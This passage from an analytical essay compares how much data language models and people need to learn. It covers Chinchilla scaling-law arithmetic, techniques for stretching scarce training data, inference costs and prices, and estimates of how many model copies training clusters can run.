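The in-context results contradict the broad version of this claim. A model that works out an unknown game in about as many moves as a person, or translates a language from one book, doesn't need hundreds of experts to acquire that skill. So do some results from further training. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues got a pretrained model to follow instructions well by fine-tuning it on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small mathematics model on a single problem. Its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 36% to 73.6%, as much as it gained from training on 1,200 problems.

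This differs from a student learning from one exercise. The model made many thousands of attempts at the one problem, and it can hardly have learned algebra and geometry from it. More likely, the training made the model use mathematics it had learned in pretraining. A few examples can bring out a skill the model largely has, but Patel is mostly concerned with skills it lacks.

Models probably also learn less from an example in training than from the same example in a prompt. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) gave models new facts in both ways and tested whether they could draw simple conclusions, such as reversing a relation. Models that had the facts in the prompt generally did better than models fine-tuned on them. This fits Han and McClelland's finding that people generalized from unfamiliar material where fine-tuned models mostly failed. Patel's comparison and the ARC-AGI-3 scores can therefore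 both be right, because models learn from the experts' examples in training but learn the games in the prompt.

The two kinds of result also involve tasks of different sizes. People spent about ten minutes on each ARC-AGI-3 game and can read a grammar book in days, but a securities lawyer learns from years of practice, much of it never written down. No experiment has compared a person and a model after giving both the same several months of material from one profession. So far, the in-context results show human-level efficiency only for tasks that a person can learn quickly and that fit in a prompt and a folder of notes.

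Patel's figure of hundreds of experts reflects what developers buy, which may be more than a model needs. Putting a manual in the prompt may teach the same skill from far less material, but the model then has to process the manual again in every session. Over billions of sessions, that processing can cost more than hiring several hundred experts once, even when the manual would have been enough to teach the skill.

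## Scaling laws and the trade of compute for data

Larger models generally need less text to reach a given loss, and the brain has far more connections than any known language model has weights. People may therefore learn from so little text partly because their networks are so large. If that were the whole explanation, developers could train models on as little text as people need by making the models larger and paying for the extra computation. Scaling laws can be used to estimate how much data larger models would save.

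### The Chinchilla formula

Most such estimates start from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, after training more than 400 language models. It goes by the name of Chinchilla, a larger model they then built according to their findings. It predicts the loss L as

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens of training text. Researchers choose the other five numbers to fit the results of actual training runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its corpus became, because nobody can always tell from the words so far which word comes next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having too few weights to store the patterns of language, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having seen too little text. Both shrink slowly. With b at about 0.37, it takes 6.7 times as much text to halve the last term.

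Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to train a larger model on less text. The compute-optimal split between model size and training text is the one that gives the lowest loss. For Chinchilla, it was about 20 tokens per weight.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the Hoffmann team's results from a published graph and found that the team's 2022 constants fitted them badly. The team's fitting program had stopped too early. The 2022 constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per weight, which contradicted the team's other analyses, while the corrected constants imply about 20.

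| Constants | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed Chinchilla's advice on how to split a compute budget between model size and training data, after testing how much that advice depends on details of the original analysis.

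### An infinitely large model

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses the formula to argue that size cannot explain people's advantage. He starts from a compute-optimal model and asks how much less text it would need if it could have as many weights as it liked. At the optimum, shifting a little of the budget from weights to text, or back, no longer lowers the loss. That condition works out as

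a · A/Nᵃ = b · B/Dᵇ

so the loss from limited size is b/a times the loss from limited text. If N then grows without limit, the first of these disappears. The total stays the same if the loss from limited text rises to (1 + b/a) times its old value, and that happens when D shrinks by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, making a compute-optimal model infinitely large would reduce the data it needs to reach the same loss by a factor of 8.5 with the 2022 constants, or 7.1 with the corrected ones. Patel rounds this to ten. A, B, E and the compute budget cancel out of the calculation, so the factor is the same for small and large compute-optimal models.

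Most of the saving comes early, while the computation keeps rising. With the corrected constants, the trade looks like this:

| Weights, relative to the optimum | Text needed for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as many | 1/3.5 | 2.9 times as much |
| 20 times | 1/4.1 | 4.8 times |
| 100 times | 1/5.3 | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 1/6.3 | 160 times |
| Unlimited | 1/7.1 | Unlimited |

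Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and a frontier model has roughly 5 trillion weights, a ratio of 20. Knoche uses 150 trillion synapses and a rumored 10 trillion weights for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a ratio of 15. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, a brain-sized model would need about a quarter as much text as today's largest model. But a person needs only 1/180,000 of the text used to train Qwen 3.

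Many models are not compute-optimal, though. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on far more text than is optimal under the formula. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, an infinitely large model could match it with an eleventh of the text. The smallest has 8 billion weights and was trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, and an infinitely large model could match it with about 1/170 of the text. So part of the gap in the headline figures exists because developers chose to save money on inference.

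Patel says the result follows because the formula adds the two losses independently, and newer research has shown that they are not independent. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens and found that extra text helped the large ones more, where Chinchilla predicts the same benefit for all. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, got a better fit to more than 500 training runs by raising the sum to a power:

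L = E + (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᵏ

On their two main sets of runs, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new formula's errors were mostly a half to a third as large as the old formula's. But k doesn't affect Patel's calculation, because two models have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal. With the new exponents, the saving from infinite size is still limited, to between 2.6-fold and 8.6-fold, though Patel was wrong about why.

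### Far outside the tested range

Hoffmann's team trained models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and the formula assumes that no token is repeated. A brain with 100 trillion synapses that receives 200 million tokens of language has 500,000 synapses for every token. The closest runs in the 2022 data are a handful with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, and 0.4 is still 200,000 times the brain's ratio. Those runs had unexpectedly high losses, up to 70% above other runs with similar compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues left the worst five out of their fit.

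If we apply the formula to the brain anyway, it predicts the same loss as for a compute-optimal model with 54 million weights trained on 1.4 billion tokens of text. Such a model is less than half the size of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model whose text soon drifted off topic. An adult is plainly more capable than that, so the formula does not describe people.

Patel concludes that people learn in a better way, but other explanations are possible. The brain may learn from more than language. If what a child sees, which Knoche estimates is equivalent to 600 trillion tokens, counts as training data, the brain has about four to six tokens per synapse, a ratio well within the range researchers have tested. Loss may also be the wrong measure for the comparison. It measures how well a learner predicts the next token, and Knoche points out that language models were already better at this than people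 in 2022. Nobody knows what loss an educated adult would need to reach to count as equally capable.

A synapse may also be equivalent to more than one weight. In 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues found that imitating a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron took an artificial network of five to eight layers. Byrnes doubts that all this detail is useful for computation. He notes that a physicist may need 22 parameters to describe a transistor, but for computing it is either on or off.

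*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) identifies two flaws in the Chinchilla formula that matter especially when a large network has little data. The formula treats a repeated token as a new one, and it cannot represent overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Several groups have now run the experiments needed to study this case.

### Going over the same text again

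The simplest way to stretch a corpus is to repeat it. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues proposed that each repetition is worth a little less than the one before. If a model sees U different tokens and then goes over them R more times, the text is worth

U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

tokens of fresh text, where R* measures how slowly the value of repetition wears off. They found R* to be about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the original text, and no number of passes is worth more than about 16 times. Up to four passes, the developer pays almost nothing for this, since four times as much fresh text would take just as much computation.

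The upper limit is too optimistic. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models for up to 16 passes and found that the loss eventually rises, and rises sooner in larger models. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty proportional to R × N/U, where R is the number of repeats, N the number of weights and U the number of unique tokens. Under this law, it is often better to train a larger model for fewer passes. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model with 2.2 billion weights trained for three passes did better than one with 700 million weights trained for ten, the combination given by the Chinchilla formula.

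A stronger remedy is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step, so a pattern has to recur in the text to have a lasting effect on the weights. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Kim and colleagues, who estimated the 5.17-fold saving mentioned at the start, needed about 30 times the usual amount for their largest models.

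Their experiment is also the most direct test of Patel's infinitely large model. With enough weight decay, the loss kept falling as they increased the model's size from 150 million to 1.4 billion weights, on only 200 million tokens of text. They estimated by extrapolation that an infinitely large model would need 2.29 times less text than the usual method. The model with 1.4 billion weights already needed 2.09 times less, so making it larger would help little. This supports Patel more strongly than the Chinchilla formula does, because these models had up to seven weights per token. That ratio is still far below 500,000.

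Averaging several models helped more. Models that start from different random weights learn somewhat different patterns, and five of them together reached a saving of 3.75. The figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. If each of the five went through the text about 16 times, as the recipe suggests, they took 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in all, enough to train one compute-optimal model on 100 times as much fresh text. The developer does not have to run all five afterwards. In a similar test, a single small model trained on the output of eight kept 83% of the benefit.

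Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed when they gave an existing model further training in mathematics. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens and averaged together scored 40.6% on three sets of problems, against 39.2% for one model trained the ordinary way on 73 billion. Some of that gain came from correcting a poor setting so that the weights were adjusted after smaller batches of text. This raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, but the same change was not made for the model trained on 73 billion. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) likewise finds that smaller batches can give a lower loss on repeated text, even when training must finish by a fixed deadline.

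Other techniques add to these gains. Xu and colleagues had their models process each passage a second time with random words blanked out. This discouraged memorization and, on top of strong weight decay, helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. In NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest that allows 100 million tokens and unlimited computation, the gains had reached about 13-fold by 2026. The method behind that result trains a series of models, each partly on the predictions of the one before.

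So far these methods have shifted the curve without making it steeper. When Kim and colleagues compared their methods on corpora of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, loss fell at nearly the same rate with every method as the text increased, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. If that pattern holds for corpora thousands of times larger, each method would reduce the data needed by a constant factor at any scale. If people are on a different curve, as Patel believes, these methods have not reproduced it.

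### Inventing, simulating and thinking longer

A developer can also use a scarce corpus to produce more text. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, a program finds pairs of documents on related subjects, and a model learns to write one from the other. That model then writes new documents based on the whole corpus. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model how the words within a document are related, and this method also uses what different documents have in common. On models with 3 and 6 billion weights, it gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given. If scores rise steadily with each doubling of the text, a sixfold increase in real text would give the same improvement. The method requires a search through the corpus and a second model, and writing each token takes about a third as much computation as training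 on it, if the two models are equally large.

Lee and colleagues (2026) instead began training with data that contains no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change at each step according to a rule about their neighbors. The researchers generated many grids, each with its own random rule, and trained a model to predict what came next, which required inferring the rule. After 160 million tokens of this, the model learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. It also did better than a model that had first received 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. The model had apparently acquired a useful prior, a tendency to infer hidden rules, which saved computation as well as data.

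*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) tests a language model that does more computation on each word. It passes text through the same layer 16 or 24 times, whereas a standard model uses a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Repeating the layer adds computation without adding capacity to memorize. With 10 million words of training text, this raised the average score on three tests from 45.1 to 45.8. Ten times as much text adds about 18 points, so the gain is equivalent to perhaps a tenth more text, and it took 15 times the computation. Using that computation to train a standard model for 146 passes over the text lowered the score to 41.5.

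The largest saving in data comes from outside language. Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), learned to simulate the video game *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practiced inside its own simulation. It became the first program to obtain diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, without playing the real game. Earlier programs that learned from recordings used 100 times as much data and did worse. Dreamer 4 needed a record of the players' key presses for only about 100 of the hours, so it could learn most of what it knew about the game from video alone. Still, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time play, and a simulator for one game is much easier to learn than one for office work or conversation.

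| Method | Data saved | Computation paid |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the text | Nearly 4-fold | About the same as for fresh text |
| One large model, strong weight decay | 2.1-fold | Enough for 33 times as much fresh text |
| Five such models, averaged | 3.75-fold | Enough for 100 times as much fresh text |
| Blanked-out words | 1.3-fold | About double |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | Perhaps 6-fold | A search, a second model and its writing |
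| Cellular automata | 1.4- to 1.6-fold | None; training takes less |
| Recursive transformer | About 1.1-fold | 5.6 to 15 times as much |
| Dreamer 4 | 100-fold | Training a simulator and running it for every imagined step |

The amount of extra computation needed to make up for limited data also varies between fields. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026), a study of particle physics, found that reaching a given loss took about ten times as much computation with repeated data as with fresh data.

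Some of these savings can be combined. Kim and colleagues measured their saving against a method that already repeated the text, so the combined saving might approach 20-fold. That would reduce the gap between Qwen 3 and a person from 180,000-fold to about 9,000-fold. If the model's greater breadth accounts for another factor of 100 to 1,000, as seems plausible, a gap of roughly 10- to 100-fold would remain. This estimate is very loose, because the experiments used small models and nobody has measured breadth. But it shows that known methods and a fairer comparison could remove most of the original gap and still leave people needing far less data than models. The BabyLM results support this, since models trained on about as many words as a child encounters still lack much of what a child knows.

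### Better learning or better data

Even if these methods exist, Patel doubts that recent progress in AI has come partly from models learning more from each example. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that developers have mostly widened and improved the data. He counts reinforcement learning as a way of producing data, because the model learns from its own successful attempts. His evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by questioning a model through its public interface, but they can't copy training tricks that way, so he reasons that catching up would take longer if the tricks mattered most.

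That argument is weaker than it looks, because training techniques spread too, through published papers and researchers who change jobs. Several of the leading open developers describe their methods in detail. Distillation also passes on whatever a model has learned, whether it came from good data or a good training method.

Two other estimates seem to contradict Patel. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, so a developer needs a sixth of the computation to get the same result a year later. Kaplan, who can draw on Anthropic records that outsiders never see, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in what models can do in recent years.

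But both are about compute efficiency, and Patel is talking about sample efficiency. A model that uses only some of its weights for each token needs less computation but may need just as much text. Estimates of algorithmic progress also tend to count any improvement that extra computation does not explain, including improvements from better data. So Patel could be right that models need nearly as many examples as before, even if Kaplan is right that they need far less computing power. The published sizes of training corpora grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla to 36 trillion for Qwen 3 in three years. This is consistent with Patel's claim, but developers would have used more text anyway while it was cheap. Training a 2023 model on 2026 text, and a 2026 model on 2023 text, would provide much better evidence, but the leading companies disclose neither their text nor their methods.

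### Is a learning method missing?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalize far worse than people do. His best argument concerns mathematics and programming. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving, so a person's quick progress in those areas may rest on inherited knowledge. Software is too recent for evolution to have prepared people to write it, yet they learn to do so reliably from little practice. That suggests people have a better general method of learning than models do. Part of the difference may arise because people designed programming languages and mathematical notation to suit their own minds, but it is hard to believe that this accounts for all of it.

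Byrnes goes further and expects that someone will discover a way to train human-level AI from scratch on a single gaming GPU. He bases this more on his estimate of how much useful computation the brain does than on sample efficiency. A brain runs on 20 watts and learns everything it knows within one lifetime, so a method that efficient exists. He also says that, unlike very large language models, brains learn continually and plan with a model of the world, and that the wiring of the cortex looks nothing like the layers of a transformer.

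The forecast depends heavily on that estimate. A fast gaming GPU does around 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. It would take nearly a century to match twenty years of a brain's computation if Carlsmith's central figure is right, and about a year if his lowest plausible figure is right. Byrnes's forecast therefore requires either that the brain's computation is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range or that some method uses computation more efficiently than the brain does.

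Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, infers from the same gap that artificial general intelligence is a long way off, because nobody knows how to close it. This argument somewhat weakens forecasts that simply extend past trends in computing power, since more spending reliably adds chips but doesn't reliably produce new ideas. Byrnes has remarked that he and Bouchard largely agree about the gap, since both think something basic is missing. They disagree about how soon someone will find it, and the size of the gap is little evidence either way. A reader of Knoche's essay pointed out that a new method can also spread very fast once it works, as reinforcement learning on checkable problems did during 2025. Bouchard's conclusion also assumes that AI must learn as efficiently as people before it can do most of what they do, which is doubtful if a model can be trained once,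 at great expense, and then copied.

Knoche disagrees with both of them. He thinks that world models, replay, synthetic data, larger networks and better rewards can close most of the gap, and that developers neglected them because fresh text was easy to get. Since these methods mostly save data by using more computation, he expects training to need at least 1,000 times what the best consumer GPU can provide. Most of the table above supports him. The cellular automata are an exception, and he accepts that some methods save data without much extra computation, but he expects researchers to exhaust them. However, a survey of known methods cannot rule out an unknown one that needs less computation. Each known method also saves only a modest amount of data in language, and nobody has yet shown that combining them would let a model learn from as little data as a person does.

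Patel, who shares Sutskever's view of human learning, says the AI companies hope to get around the problem by automating AI research first and leaving sample efficiency to the automated researchers. Research on learning methods suits this plan fairly well, because a program can run an experiment and measure the loss without waiting for people. Patel thinks it is still an open question whether models that need so many examples can find a method that needs few.

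## What it costs to copy a model and to run the copies

However much data a model needs, its owner can copy the trained model, which nobody can do with a person. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton traces this difference to the hardware. Manufacturers build digital chips so precisely that the same calculation produces the same result on every chip. This precision takes energy, but it lets the same weights run on any suitable machine. Hinton calls such a model immortal because its weights can still be used after a machine running them breaks.

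He contrasts it with "mortal" computation, in which what a device learns is lost when its hardware fails. An analog device could use far less power if it learned to exploit its own quirks, such as one component that conducts slightly better than its neighbor, but what it learned would be useless on a device with different quirks. Brains have the same limitation, because learning adjusts a person's synapses to suit that person's own neurons. Nobody can measure all 150 trillion synapses, and a complete list of the measurements would be little use to a brain with different wiring.

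People therefore pass on what they know by teaching, which Hinton describes as slow and painful. At Knoche's figure of 4 bits per token, a teacher who speaks 150 words a minute produces about 13 bits a second, while a fast network connection carries 10 billion bits a second. These rates exaggerate the difference, because a well-prepared student can learn a great deal from one sentence, and much of a weights file covers what the student already knows.

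### Storing a model and keeping it ready

A model with one trillion weights at one byte each fills a terabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second. Amazon's list price for standard cloud storage has long been about 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, so keeping the file there costs about $23 a month. Sending it out of Amazon's network costs roughly another $90.

The expense begins when someone runs the model, because its weights have to fit in GPU memory and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes. A terabyte of weights needs at least 13 H100s, or 16 in practice, because they come in servers of eight. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, 16 H100s cost $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month, even if the model sits idle.

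### How one machine serves many copies

Those GPUs can serve many sessions at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion weights fill 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. The example uses an Nvidia rack of 72 linked GPUs, whose memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second to the processors. The processors have to read the weights for every token they produce, and reading them all takes a little under a thousandth of a second.

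With a single user, each reading yields one token, so the rack produces at most about 1,150 tokens a second. But with batching, the same reading can serve every user waiting for a token. In theory, the rack can produce about 670,000 tokens a second for 870 simultaneous users, nearly 600 times as many. Beyond 870 users, arithmetic limits the rack instead of memory, and adding users only makes the answers slower.

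Each session also needs its own memory. The program saves intermediate results for every token of the conversation to avoid recalculating them. For Kimi K2.6, these results take up 280 megabytes after 8,000 tokens and about 4.5 gigabytes after 128,000, and the processors have to read them for each new token. After comparing its calculations with 111 real test runs, Epoch AI estimated that a rack can produce about 400,000 output tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens. At 35 tokens a second per user, the minimum Epoch AI assumes users want, the rack could run about 11,000 sessions at once.

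Longer prompts sharply reduce the number of tokens a machine can produce each second. Epoch AI estimates that the latest two generations of Nvidia racks sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with prompts of 25,000, and 500 million with prompts of 128,000. Agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, tend to need long prompts. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real coding sessions of up to 200 turns, with prompts that average 27,000 tokens and reach 131,000. The test measures how many agents a system can run per megawatt when each must produce 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second. A machine can run fewer copies when each has to work faster or handle longer prompts.

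The same figures give a rough estimate of energy. Such a rack draws about 120 kilowatts, or perhaps 150 with cooling:

150,000 watts ÷ 400,000 tokens per second ≈ 0.4 joules per token

A 1,000-token answer then takes about 0.1 watt-hours, the same order of magnitude as the 0.34 watt-hours Altman gives for an average query. A copy that writes 10 tokens a second uses about 4 watts, a fifth of what a brain uses. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the same copy uses about forty times as much power, or 150 watts. Both wattages assume full racks, and a half-empty rack uses more energy per token.

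### Prices per token and per task

At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a million tokens use about one cent of electricity with short prompts and about 40 cents with very long ones. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6's developer charged $4 for a million output tokens, and OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. Most of the price therefore covers things other than electricity, mainly chips, their idle time and, at some companies, profit.

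Customers also pay for the text an agent reads. Epoch AI estimates that, with this input included in the price, $300 buys a software engineer about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 or 5 million from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. That is $12 per million output tokens for Kimi and $60 for Claude. At those rates, a copy of Kimi that writes 10 tokens a second around the clock costs about $10 a day, and a copy of Claude costs about $52.

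How fast prices are falling depends on what you hold constant. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

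*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline, based on 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. After Zhu adjusted for quality, prices fell by about 52% a year, whereas a 13-fold fall is a drop of 92%. Part of the difference is probably that Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while many customers pay for something else. Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it shifted the estimated yearly price change by two thirds of its size.

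Zhu also found that the price of completing a task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens and their token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Developers have good reason to let models use more tokens, since a model that reasons for longer can match one that had more training. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour's worth of a programmer's work. At $10 per million tokens, that work cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the programmer. Total use is growing too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's own researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month.

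So a buyer who is content with last year's performance pays much less each year, while one who always wants the best model may not save anything. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article added that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, which may explain some of the fall in prices. Another reader pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and somebody to approve it, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly.

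### How many copies a training cluster can run

When training ends, the developer still has the hardware. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating one token takes about 2N. If the training took time T, the cluster did 6ND/T operations a second. At the same rate, it can generate

(6ND / T) ÷ 2N = 3D / T tokens per second

The size of the model cancels out. With 30 trillion training tokens and 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, this gives

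3 × 30,000,000,000,000 ÷ 8,640,000 ≈ 10 million tokens per second

That is enough to run a million copies at 10 tokens a second each. This speed is close to that of human thought, which Epoch AI puts at around 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second.

A developer can run so many copies because models need so much training data. Training on that much data is expensive and takes a large cluster, which can then run the copies. Suppose a model of the same size could learn from 200 million tokens, about as many as a person learns from. A cluster just large enough to train it in 100 days could generate only about 70 tokens a second, enough for seven copies. A person learns and works with the same brain, which can only be in one place.

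In practice the workforce is smaller. Chips spend more time waiting for memory when generating text than when training. Epoch AI assumes that they reach 5 to 30% of their peak rate when generating text, compared with the 40% that Meta reported for training. Running the model with less precise numbers than in training can roughly double the peak rate, which recovers some of the loss. Together, these effects leave between 2.6 and 16 million tokens a second. Copies also use more words than people do. If an hour of programming takes 100,000 to 1 million tokens, that is 28 to 280 tokens a second. The cluster could then match between 9,000 and 560,000 programmers at a time, but only on tasks the model can do.

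Long prompts also use capacity, and the developer needs chips to train the next model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 44% of its chips to run models in 2025. The developer can raise output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 by having a small model draft several tokens ahead for the large one to check in a single step. It can also distill the model into a smaller one or rent more chips.

### Published counts

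*Counting AGIs* describes how Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation for GPT-4. He assumed a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days and calculated 3 million tokens a second, or 300,000 copies. He expected each later generation to have ten times as many weights and ten times as much training data, which would give 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. Only the extra data raises the count, because extra weights increase the compute needed to train the model and to run each copy by the same factor.

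Karnofsky's much larger number comes from assuming a much larger training run. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagined a human-level system that takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train, perhaps around 2036, and 10¹⁴ FLOP a second to run. The same amount of computation used to train it could run about 300 million copies for a year. By the same arithmetic, the 10²⁶ FLOP used in a large training run today would be enough to run only about 32,000 copies for a year.

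In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the leading company runs 200,000 copies of a coding model in March 2027, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects millions of instances running at 10 to 100 times human speed by about 2027, though he notes that slow software and the physical world may hold them back. For example, a faster copy would still have to wait for a laboratory culture to grow.

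Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's chips were equivalent to in 2025, when they were producing around 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person's thoughts in an eight-hour day amount to 240,000 tokens, that output equals 80 million workers. Using the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for programming tasks instead gives 2.4 to 24 million. The combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% chance that the true number lies between 400,000 and 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a brain, the method used in some earlier forecasts, gives only about 100,000, because a brain does far more operations per word than a model.

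*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI chips manufacturers can make from 2025 through 2027, given the expected memory supply. If these chips ran the most capable current models day and night, they could supply as many hours of work as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could match 8 billion.

| Estimate | Hardware | Result |
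|---|---|---|
| Davidson | GPT-4's training cluster | 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second |
| The 3D/T formula | A cluster that trains on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days | 1 million copies at 10 tokens a second |
| *AI 2027* | One company in March 2027 | 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 top programmers at 30 times normal speed |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models in 2025 | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) |
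| Cold Takes | Computation equal to a 10³⁰ FLOP training run | About 300 million copies for a year |
| Li and Bye | AI chips made in 2025–2027 | Hours of 140 to 700 million employees |

Most of the spread in the last column comes from differences in how much hardware each estimate includes and how many tokens it counts as a person's work, so the estimates disagree less than they appear to. None of them measures how many jobs the copies could do.

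*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li's measure of capacity accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By this measure, each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

Epoch AI wrote in May that demand for tokens seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, which would push up the price of the largest models and leave everyday users with smaller ones. Anthropic had already cut its customers' quotas during busy hours. Li and Bye see the opposite danger, that there will be too little demand for the available chips. If a fifth of the chips in their count earned money at today's prices, they would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but the leading developers' revenue will reach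 only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it keeps growing fivefold a year. Unless demand grows faster, prices will have to fall or many of the possible copies will never run.

### What a new copy doesn't know

A new copy lacks local knowledge of the workplace it joins, and it doesn't know about events after its training ended unless it can look them up. If two copies use the same faulty software in different offices, each may spend a morning finding the same fault.

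But once one instance has read a firm's files, the firm can copy that preparation too. The text of a 128,000-token session takes up about half a megabyte. The 4.5 gigabytes of saved results for Kimi K2.6 would take about four seconds to send at 10 gigabits a second. A firm can therefore turn one well-briefed agent into a hundred, which it can't do with an employee. Each copy needs memory to hold the briefing, and the briefing leaves out anything that nobody wrote down.

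### Pooling what copies learn

Hinton believes that copies of a model can share what they learn better by combining changes in their weights than by exchanging notes. Thousands of copies can each train on different data and then average those changes, so that every copy benefits from all the data. In the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he said this makes them "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". He gives it as one reason why a chatbot has thousands of times more knowledge than any one person.

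This is accurate as an account of training. Developers put copies of the model on many groups of GPUs, give each group a different part of the data and combine the adjustments before changing the weights. The copies can also train separately for many steps before they are combined. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues at DeepMind had eight groups train separately for 500 steps at a time before averaging, and the result was as good as with constant communication. The copies need a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues found in 2017 that averaging two small networks worked well if they had begun with the same random weights and badly otherwise.

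Pooling adjustments from many copies lets a model process a huge amount of data in a few months, but it doesn't reduce the number of examples the model needs. It also has diminishing returns, because averaging a thousand adjustments gives a more reliable direction but not a step a thousand times as long. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that beyond a certain point, processing more examples in parallel barely speeds up training. If only one copy in a thousand trains on a rare fact, averaging shrinks the resulting change in the weights to a thousandth of its size.

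Most deployed systems don't pool learning this way. Many customers share one set of fixed weights, so a change for one would affect all the others. Developers instead train a later version on records of some conversations. This pools the copies' experience, but often only after months.

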